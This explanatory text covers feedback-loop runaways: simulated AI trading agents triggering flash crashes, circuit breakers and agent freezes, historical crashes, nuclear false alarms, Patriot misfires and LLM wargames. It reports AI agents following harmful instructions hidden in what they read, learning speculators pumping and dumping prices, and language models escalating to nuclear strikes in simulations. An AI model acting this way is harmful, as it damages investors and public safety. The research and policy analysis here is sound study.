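They then added agents that each held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. The popular open-source system TradingAgents takes at least that long to decide. Each simulated agent bought or sold with the probabilities measured in the first test. The researchers ran each setting 50 times and counted any fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash.

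The fake headline about an investigation barely moved the price without agents. It caused a flash crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 per cent with 150, 92 per cent with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The results for the other two models were similar. With 400 agents, the price recovered within minutes, but the investors who owned the agents lost 5.2 per cent of their holdings on average.

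Two hundred agents hold only 60,000 shares, half as many as in the sale that lowered the price by 2.6 per cent. Even if nearly all of them sell within 240 seconds, the formula gives a fall of only about 2.9 per cent. The actual falls were larger because each agent sold everything in one order, some orders arrived close together, and each sale moved the price further as the market became more volatile. Two hundred agents no longer caused a crash when each split its sale into four parts, or when volatility had no effect on price impact.

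The crash after the false headline came mainly from correlated behaviour, because the agents were reacting to the same news rather than to one another. Luna's agents ignored price changes, but 300 of them crashed the market every time. DeepSeek's agents also sold because the price had fallen, which added a feedback loop. With 300 of them in the market, the 120,000-share sale caused a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs without any false news.

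They also deepened the larger crash. The table's last column applies the forced-selling formula, s/(1 − g), to the results. The gain it gives is only an average, because the agents run out of shares to sell.

| DeepSeek agents | Time between decisions | Deepest fall | Implied gain, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.2% | 0 |
| 200 | 240 seconds | 13.8% | 0.33 |
| 400 | 240 seconds | 17.3% | 0.47 |
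| 800 | 240 seconds | 23.7% | 0.61 |
| 400 | 120 seconds | 24.6% | 0.63 |
| 400 | 60 seconds | 35.9% | 0.74 |

Faster decisions made the crash worse because the value traders had less time to absorb the same shares. By the formula, when 400 agents sell all 120,000 shares, the price falls about 6 percentage points further if the sales take 240 seconds and 25 points further if they take 60. In the simulation, the extra falls were about 8 and 27 points.

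Gemini's agents steadied the price somewhat by buying after falls, but they also sold once their own holdings were down, so overall they made the larger crash slightly worse. With 400 of them it reached 10.8 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for DeepSeek's agents. Luna's agents left it at 9.2 per cent, and a mixture of the three models gave 12.8 per cent.

### Why stopping an agent worked better than selling its shares

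Wang and Saxena tried several controls on the same market. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | 120,000-share sale | Larger crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
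| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange's pause copied a rule that American exchanges apply to large companies' shares. Trading stops if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5 per cent above or below its average over the previous five minutes. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, and the fake headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs.

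Requiring a second source worked when it stopped every agent from acting on the headline, but it could not help when agents were reacting to prices. If the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88 per cent of runs. Checking only the source's name would probably not have stopped the four real hoaxes, which included a tweet from a genuine news account and a release from a press wire.

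The loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent, and the position limit capped its holdings at 300 shares. These limits kept agents from deepening the larger crash. They were less effective against the headline because agents sold before they had lost anything. Of the runs with the headline, 6 per cent still ended in a crash.

The freeze was the most reliable single control. It blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without waiting for a language model to respond.

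A stop-loss order set at the same 3 per cent loss had the opposite effect from the loss limit, because it sold the agent's shares instead of stopping the agent. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half. One sale of 300 shares lowered the price by about 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one, which could push other agents past their own limits and trigger more sales. Selling all 120,000 shares at once would lower the price by $48 even at the calm-market rate, before the value traders could respond.

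Freezing the agents' ordinary orders did not solve this problem, because the stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze. In all 150 runs that combined the freeze with stop-loss orders, the larger crash turned into a collapse. To prevent the collapse, the 3 per cent limit had to stop the agent without selling its shares.

The freeze sometimes triggered when nothing was wrong. With 400 Gemini agents, this happened an average of 2.4 times per calm hour, because the agents bought after small falls and their purchases moved the price. Together, the freeze and limits cut these agents' trading by more than half, so they blocked some of the buying that can steady a market.

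The researchers also tested whether a freeze would trap investors in a falling share when the bad news was true. They cut the share's true value by 8 per cent. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10 per cent below the new value, and their owners ended up worse off than investors who had kept their shares. With the freeze and limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

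### How far the simulation applies to real markets

The simulated share is thinly traded, so selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 per cent. Crashing a deeper market takes more agents. When the market was five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash every time. That is only about 1 per cent of the accounts Robinhood reported, but they would all need to hold the same share and respond as the same model would. Each simulated agent also holds about $30,000 of the share.

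Differences between agents raised the number needed for a crash. When each agent had its own decision interval, between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 per cent of headline runs and 600 did so in 97 per cent. When agents had five different investing styles, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4 per cent of runs, but 400 still did so every time. Mixed styles also introduced a new risk, because some of the Luna agents now followed trends, although Luna had never sold on price alone before. The larger crash deepened from 9.2 to 12.7 per cent with 400 agents of mixed styles.

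The trading probabilities come from only nine answers per market situation, so the researchers resampled these answers to see how much the results could change. The larger crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent in most samples. For 800 Gemini agents facing the smaller sale, however, the share of runs with a crash ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so the main test's figure of 92 per cent is very uncertain.

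The main result is better supported, because it held when the researchers had Luna make a fresh decision for each agent, using prices the other agents had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the measured probabilities.

The simulation also has only one share, and it leaves out the professional market makers and cross-market traders who could absorb some of the agents' sales. But its value traders always know that the share is worth $100 and never stop buying, whereas many firms stopped in May 2010.

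### When investors must guess what others will do

Sharing a model does not always lead agents to act alike. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, tested AI investors in a fund that can suffer something like a bank run. Thirty of the fund's 50 investors choose whether to withdraw their money now or stay, while the other 20 always stay. Withdrawing pays 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out, which hurts those who remain. If W investors withdraw, staying pays

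(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

Here θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws but only 0.79 if the other 29 do, so it makes sense to do whatever everyone else does. This is true for θ from 0.5 to a little over 0.75. Above that, staying is better whatever the others do.

The first type of AI investor was a simple program that learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. It kept an estimate of what each choice was worth and updated the estimate after each result:

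new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

In one version of the test, the fund succeeded with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who stayed. The average payoff was the same as before, but the programs learned to withdraw together even when staying was better. The researchers call this the "hot stove effect", after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

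Suppose the fund succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a program values staying at 1.6. Five failures in a row would reduce its estimate to 0.94, less than the certain payoff of 1 from withdrawing. The program would then usually withdraw and have few chances to learn that staying was better. Its withdrawals would also lower the payoff for investors who stayed, making them more likely to withdraw.

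The second type of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Each copy received the same instructions and decided separately. The copies agreed when θ was very low or very high, and the risk of failure made little difference because they calculated average payoffs. At values in between, some withdrew and some stayed because they had different expectations about what the others would do. They acted more alike when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ, which gave them a basis for predicting one another.

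In Wang and Saxena's test, the false headline gave nearly every copy of DeepSeek's newer model the same reason to sell, whereas R1 had no single best answer in the fund's middle range. Agents that share a model may therefore be most dangerous when the news seems to suggest one obvious response. The fund experiment tested only one language model and told it exactly how payoffs worked, so investors with less information may not respond in such varied ways.

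### Agents that learn to exploit trend-followers

Agents can also learn to profit from other traders' feedback loops. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reports research by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein on simulated AI speculators that plan ahead. These programs learn from rewards and are not language models that read the news.

Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a simulated market with three kinds of trader. Trend-followers buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs trade against wrong prices, but only up to a limit. A few well-informed speculators choose their trades by considering how present prices will affect later profits.

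The speculators learn to buy heavily at the same time, which raises the price and attracts the trend-followers. Slides by Goldstein (2026) show the speculators later selling together and the price dropping sharply. The trend-followers' reactions create the feedback loop, which the speculators start and then profit from by selling. The speculators can also do the reverse, driving a price too low before buying.

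Each speculator can learn the strategy from prices and profits without being told to cooperate, so banning messages between trading programs would not prevent it. These speculators are a less clear example of damage without understanding than the booksellers' programs, because they take account of how their trades will change the market.

Aldridge and Krawciw report that the strategy emerges when trend-following is strong. They also summarise a related study of learning arbitrageurs with uncertain information. In some markets these agents failed to coordinate, which steadied prices. In others they learned to ride a bubble together, which made prices less stable. All these results come from simulations, so they show that agents can learn such strategies but not how often agents in real markets will.

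### How trouble spreads through messages

Agents increasingly exchange messages as well as trades. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. A false claim or harmful instruction might pass from one agent to the next in this way. If k agents read each message, and each has a probability p of accepting it and passing it on, then

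branching ratio = k × p

If each reader has a 10 per cent chance of passing the message on, five readers per message give a branching ratio of 0.5, and 20 readers give a ratio of 2.

Wang and Saxena apply this model using published tests of how often AI agents follow harmful instructions hidden in what they read. The most resistant AI model in one set of tests followed them 10.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, if ten agents read each message, the branching ratio is 1.07 and one affected agent has a 14 per cent chance of starting an outbreak that keeps growing. With 20 readers, the chance is 85 per cent.

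These figures probably overstate the risk, because an agent that follows an instruction may not pass it on. The model also leaves out saturation and assumes that each agent responds independently. Agents that run on the same AI model might not respond independently, since a message that works on one copy is likely to work on others.

Making agents more resistant lowers p, and limiting how many agents can read a message lowers k. Halving either one halves the branching ratio. Cutting p to a tenth would leave the ratio unchanged if each message also reached ten times as many agents.

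Nagaraj and Lee add that agents may influence one another through persuasion as well as technical connections. In their model, splitting the technical network does not contain an outbreak if persuasion alone can keep it going. Their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured these branching ratios in a real market.

Falling prices can spread a sell-off even if every agent rejects every harmful message, because one agent's sales may give others sensible reasons to sell. Isolating compromised agents would not stop this spread, because the agents that continue it are working as intended.

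## What stops a runaway, and when the stop makes it worse

Markets try to stop runaways with *circuit breakers*, rules that automatically pause trading when a measured quantity, usually a price, crosses a limit. Any mechanism for stopping a runaway has to act before the loop has done most of its damage, use a signal the loop can't distort, and reduce activity without adding any. The system also has to be safe while paused.

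Some of the safety devices in earlier cases fail one of these tests. A relay that disconnects a power line pushes the load onto other lines, and stop-loss orders add sales to a falling market. Slowing the senders on a congested network passes because it only removes traffic. Pausing is impossible for an aircraft in flight but fairly safe for a market, since most investors can wait 15 minutes to trade. However, investors who have borrowed money cannot reduce their risk during the pause.

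### How the American rules work

American exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the current version. Each morning a central data system calculates the levels 7, 13 and 20 per cent below the S&P 500's previous close. From 9:30 a.m. it compares the index with these levels every second. If the index has fallen 7 per cent, the exchanges halt trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes. Each share's main exchange then reopens trading in it with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.

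A fall of 13 per cent leads to another 15-minute halt. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. The Flash Crash of 2010 did not trigger a market-wide halt in shares because the lowest threshold was then 10 per cent and the Dow fell about 9 per cent.

Individual shares have price bands, which regulators approved in 2012. The bands are set 5 per cent either side of a large company's five-minute average price, and they can trigger a five-minute trading pause. Wang and Saxena copied this rule in their simulation. The bands catch sudden moves but not steady ones, because the average follows the price. A share that falls 1 per cent a minute stays only about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, so it could lose 18 per cent in 20 minutes without a pause.

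The SEC's Market Access Rule, which Knight Capital broke, also requires brokers' systems to reject orders that exceed preset limits on credit, price or size before they reach an exchange. Exchanges offer *kill switches*, which cancel all of a firm's waiting orders and block new ones. European rules require trading firms to have one, but the SEC's rule does not. Order limits act faster than any halt, but they apply to one firm or customer at a time, so they would not stop a thousand customers from each selling a modest holding at the same moment.

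### 24 August 2015: a breaker with old prices

On Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in Asia, American shares plunged as trading opened. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip because the official index never fell more than 5.2 per cent.

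The index was wrong because it used prices only from each share's main exchange, and the New York Stock Exchange opened many shares late that morning, partly by hand. By 9:35 it had opened 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. It is unclear whether the missed halt did any harm, since SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40, well before a 15-minute halt would have ended.

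The price bands had the opposite problem and caused 1,278 pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, about three per product. Most of these products were funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this reliably when many of those shares had not started trading. The quantity of bids and offers near the market price was more than 90 per cent below normal for these products.

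Pauses were supposed to give buyers time to return, but often they didn't. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, a set of notes from the trade association SIFMA, records that market makers often stayed out of the reopening auctions, which kept the cycle going. ICI, which represents investment funds, blamed the lack of a common reopening procedure. Even so, four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no pauses that day.

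The exchanges later changed how they set the bands at the opening. ThinkAdvisor's *How exchange rules can ease turbulent markets* (2017) explains that they had used the midpoint between the opening bid and offer, which can be far from a sensible price when few people are trading. They switched to the previous day's closing price, which the morning's selling cannot move.

### March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

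The market-wide breaker acted four times as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The table gives falls from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halt mechanism worked, with more than 9,000 shares and funds halting promptly and every share in the S&P 500 reopening within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weak point was the futures exchange in Chicago, which did not receive the automatic message. Its staff halted trading manually about a minute late, after hearing about the halts on a conference call, and about 4,400 contracts traded during the delays.

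It is harder to judge whether the halts helped. The Working Group, a body of the exchanges and the brokers' regulator with advisers from large trading and investment firms, concluded that the halts calmed the market, since prices became less volatile after trading resumed. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening. The first 15 minutes are usually the most volatile part of the day, so prices would probably have steadied somewhat anyway.

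Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the halts ended. They still concluded that the halts helped overall, partly because investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The economist Hui Chen doubts that the halts were needed. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen says the data show "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. The market may simply have been reacting to very bad news.

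### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300 share index rose or fell 5 per cent from its previous close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. A move of 7 per cent would close the market for the day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index reached the 5 per cent threshold at 1:12 p.m. on Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the market closed for the day at 1:33. On Thursday the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., and the market closed a minute or two after reopening, after less than a quarter of an hour of trading in total.

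The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the next day. Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* quotes the regulator as saying that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had led investors to sell as the index neared the thresholds.

The two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the current American rule. After the first halt, investors knew that a small further fall would prevent them from selling until the next day. The United States had made a similar mistake. On 27 October 1997 a 4.5 per cent fall in the Dow halted trading for half an hour. The index reached the next threshold 24 minutes after the market reopened, and trading ended for the day. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

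### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The Chinese regulator was describing the *magnet effect*, in which traders sell early because they fear a halt, and so make the halt more likely. The breaker therefore raises the gain of the selling loop. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 2 per cent and the gain, g, is 0.5. The total fall, by the forced-selling formula s/(1 − g), is 4 per cent, which is too small to trigger a halt set at 5 per cent. If fear of a halt raises g to 0.6, the same news produces a 5 per cent fall and trading halts.

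This can happen without panic. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models rational investors. The optimistic ones hold more shares, often bought with borrowed money, and count on being able to sell if the news gets worse. A halt would prevent this, so they sell beforehand. The buyers are more pessimistic and will pay only a lower price.

The model predicts that prices will become more volatile, and sharp falls more likely, as the market nears the threshold that triggers a circuit breaker. The researchers found this pattern, along with heavier trading, in American index futures from 2013 to 2020. This fits the model, but large falls tend to come with volatile prices and heavy trading even without a circuit breaker.

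Jian and colleagues could compare trading with and without a breaker more directly, because China had one for only four days. As the index neared a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely. More traders tried to sell immediately, while the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly. Ordinary volatility did not rise, nor did the chance that the next price change would be downward. In a control period without the breaker, which also included a large price move, distance from the threshold had no significant effect on jumps.

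Four days is a very small sample, however, and investors had good reasons to sell early whether or not there was a circuit breaker. Jian and colleagues say that no major economic news came out that week. But Shine reports that the yuan fell to a five-year low, and Kohlmann (2016), in *China's regulators change rules*, reports that a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

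Research on limits for single securities is divided. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) supports the view that limits calm trading. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) finds no consensus among earlier studies, citing a magnet effect in Korean shares but a tendency for prices to reverse in Treasury bond futures. The effect may depend on what a trader stands to lose, since being unable to trade one stock for a few minutes is a smaller threat than being unable to sell anything until the next day.

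The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent in March 2020. It noted that the S&P 500 continued to fall after each halt and reached its lowest points at levels unrelated to the thresholds. These later falls are weak evidence, because the magnet effect concerns selling before a halt. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent without reaching the 7 per cent threshold. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which has never been reached and is the only one that closes the market for the day.

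If the effect is real, regulators can easily set a threshold too low. Chen, Petukhov and Wang point out in a 2017 draft that records from before a breaker existed will understate how often it will be triggered, because traders were not yet selling to get out before a halt. A 5 per cent threshold might look as if it would rarely be reached, but then halt the market repeatedly.

### One halt for everyone or many separate pauses

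As prices fell in May 2010, trading firms' separate automatic pauses removed buyers from the share market while sellers kept selling. In the futures market, an automatic five-second pause stopped trading for everyone shortly before prices there recovered.

When some buyers pause to check their data, each forced sale lowers the price further. If half of them pause, the feedback loop's gain could rise from 0.5 to 1, and the fall would no longer die away. Each firm that pauses protects itself but increases the risk to the others. A market-wide halt also stops the sales, so the price cannot fall while buyers check their data.

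A trading halt has to cover every market where people can trade the same thing, or the selling moves elsewhere. The pauses of August 2015 sometimes stopped trading in a fund but not in the shares it held, or in the shares but not in the fund. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that pauses in funds also disrupted trading in their options, which went longer without firm prices.

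Trading halts work best when a fall is caused by erroneous orders, because these can be cancelled before the market reopens. A halt does not remove bad news. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found, using a simulated market, that price limits and halts were about equally good at containing a fall caused by erroneous orders, provided they used the same price range and time window. According to the paper, this result should not be applied to falls with other causes.

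### How quickly people can respond

To stop a machine, a person has to notice a problem, work out what to do and do it. Noticing can take seconds. The captain of Lion Air flight 610 pulled back on the control column within two seconds of the first false command. But FirstEnergy's operators, who had no working alarm, took more than an hour to realise that their grid was in trouble.

Diagnosis is usually the slowest step. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the right switches, and Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop their trading program. Carrying out a decision also takes time. The futures exchange's staff needed about a minute in March 2020, although they were already on the call and a rule determined what they should do.

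Ten minutes from first sign to effective action is therefore good for an unfamiliar fault. The table applies the formula for growth during a delay, 2^(D/T), to a ten-minute response.

| Loop | Doubling time | Growth in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm | 8.5 seconds | Nearly complete |
| Code Red worm | 37 minutes | 21% |
| Booksellers' prices | 2.9 days | 0.2% |
| Simulated police patrols | about 2 years | Negligible |

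Many sudden price spikes last less than 1.5 seconds, which is too short for anyone to intervene. Loops that take seconds or minutes also need an automatic stop, but people can set the limits beforehand and decide when to restart. The difficulty with loops that take months is noticing them. A police force, for example, needs scheduled checks against data that its patrols did not produce.

Requiring a person to approve every action would not scale well either. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 AI agents each made a decision every four minutes, or 100 decisions a minute. At 30 seconds per decision, reviewing them all would take 50 people working without a break. The reviewers would also see each order separately, but the danger comes from many reasonable-looking orders arriving together.

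### What regulators propose for AI agents

In the June 2026 speech, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden said that relying on human approval for everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Euronext. The Bank is considering the market-wide trading switch that Breeden mentioned. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that the Bank is also studying herding by agents with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank.

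These are early ideas. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) notes that the speech proposed no specific rules. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that by November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was examining what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or to one another.

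Designers of a switch would first have to decide whom it stops. Halting all trading would keep buyers and sellers on equal terms, but it would need cooperation between exchanges in several countries. Even with a joint plan, two American markets halted a minute apart in March 2020. A switch for agents alone would interfere less with other investors, and an agent-only freeze worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulation. But in a real market, exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents, and the switch would also block any agents that were buying.

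Choosing what triggers a halt is just as difficult. A fall in price is easy to measure, but regulators can't tell from it whether AI models are at fault, and a market falling on true news may need to keep trading. Waiting for an official to diagnose a faulty model could take longer than the crash. Regulators would also have to decide what happens to stop-loss orders during the halt and who can restart trading. If they publish the trigger, agents that plan ahead could learn to sell just before it is reached.

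## Automated military escalation

Automated weapons might cause a *flash war*, in which each side's machines respond to the other's faster than commanders can intervene. The argument is associated with Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre compared such a war to a flash crash in the stock market and pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. A stock exchange can halt trading during a crash because buyers and sellers trade under its rules, and it can cancel trades afterwards. No authority has that power over two opposing armed forces, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

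Suppose two countries' armed drones patrol a disputed border, programmed to return fire. One drone shoots because a faulty sensor registers an attack that never happened. The other side's drones shoot back, which seems to confirm the false reading. If each shot draws more than one in return on average, the exchange grows until the drones run out or someone stops it. Each commander can switch off only their own side's drones, and whoever does so first leaves their forces exposed.

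Commanders could avoid this by keeping a person in every decision, but then they risk losing to a faster opponent. Scharre's book *Army of None* calls this competition "an arms race in speed". Nobody has yet seen a flash war, and Scharre raised the possibility as a question rather than a prediction in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race as a feedback loop between two countries. If country A spends x on its forces each year and country B spends y, then

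yearly change in x = k × y − a × x + c

yearly change in y = m × x − b × y + d

The reaction rates, k and m, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's spending. The restraints, a and b, measure how strongly the cost of each country's own forces limits its spending. The constants c and d stand for grievances that would make each country arm even if its rival were unarmed.

To find when spending runs away, leave out the grievances and suppose that both countries' spending grows at the same rate, r. The yearly change in x is then r × x, and the equations become

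(r + a) × x = k × y

(r + b) × y = m × x

Multiplying them together and cancelling x and y gives

(r + a) × (r + b) = k × m

When r is 0 the left-hand side is a × b, and it gets larger as r rises. Spending can therefore keep growing only if

k × m > a × b

The ratio of the two products is the loop's gain. If A spends an extra dollar, B eventually adds m/b dollars, and A then adds km/(ab) dollars in response.

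Spending settles, for example, if both restraints are 0.4, both reaction rates are 0.2 and both grievances are $2 billion a year, because the product of the reaction rates (0.04) is less than the product of the restraints (0.16). Each country's spending then settles at $10 billion, twice what it would spend if it ignored the other.

If both reaction rates rise to 0.5, their product is 0.25 and spending grows without limit. Each country's spending rises from $10 billion to about $62 billion in ten years, and the doubling time approaches 6.9 years. One country can prevent this by reacting less strongly. If A reacts at 0.5 but B still reacts at 0.2, the product is only 0.10, and spending settles at $30 billion for A and $20 billion for B.

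Speeding up all four rates equally would leave the gain unchanged, though a runaway would give people less time to respond. But automation may speed up only the reactions, because the people who restrain a conflict still need minutes or days to act. That would raise the gain as well.

The equations describe spending and can't predict when an arms race will lead to war. They leave out negotiation, allies, any limit on what a country can afford, and any attempt by either government to anticipate where the race is going. They also assume instant responses. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time and finds that the balance becomes unstable once the delay passes a threshold, so slower reactions are not always safer in this model.

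### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, software that simulated an attack for a computer test had somehow got into the live display. The computers automatically sent the same picture to other command centres. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data showed no missiles.

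The computers failed again on 3 June 1980. NORAD's routine messages to other command centres normally reported "000" missile launches, but a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the messages reported 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Commanders called off the alert because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual. The error came back three days later, and a memo in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some crews started their engines again.

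One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. According to a colleague, he was told of 250 missiles, then of 2,200, and was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call reported that the alarm was false. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

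In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the warning on but judged it false, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more than five. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for the podcast, writes that passing it on would almost certainly have led to retaliation. This is uncertain because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide, and the American alarms reached senior officials without leading to an attack. American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a land-based attack. Soviet leaders probably had no more time than that, and Petrov had only a fraction of that time to decide.

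In each of these cases, machines produced the warning, and people checked it against other evidence or their own judgement. Harold Brown, the American defense secretary, told Carter that such "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, because officers might have reacted more strongly during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

The alarms also exposed a possible loop between the two countries. Soviet officers might have seen American bombers preparing to take off and put their own forces on alert, which would have made the original warning look more credible. Journalists asked the Pentagon about such a "chain reaction", and an official could not rule it out. The known alarms ended before anything like this happened, so they provide little evidence of how strong the loop would have been.

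The Soviet Union later gave machines a larger role. If its Perimeter system lost contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles.

### The Patriot missile cases of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Patriot can run in either semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator approves, or automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it.

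A British Tornado was returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were far too broad. The aircraft's identification signal had probably lost power, and the battery lacked the codes to read a second type of signal. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but their training taught them to fire early and trust the system.

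*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that commanders then tried to add a human check. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone switched the launchers to "ready". In April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no real missile to intercept, its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. The military's investigation put more weight on the people involved. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Washington Post, 2004) reports the investigation's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile.

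Even a very low error rate was dangerous because the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. The two mistaken engagements amounted to about one per 20,000 flights, but they made up two of the 11 American Patriot engagements.

Neither case was a runaway, because no opposing machine responded to the Patriot's fire. After the second, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles during the invasion. The Air Force could impose this restriction because the aircraft and the batteries were on the same side.

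### Wargames with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations that tested escalation by having language models play the leaders of eight invented countries. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled all eight countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. They ran each model ten times in each of three starting situations.

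All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. Military strength rose even when the simulation began without a conflict. In that scenario, nuclear attacks made up 7 per cent of the actions chosen by the GPT-4 base model, about 0.2 per cent of those chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and none of those chosen by GPT-4 or Claude. Rivera and colleagues regard the study as a proof of concept and warn that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results.

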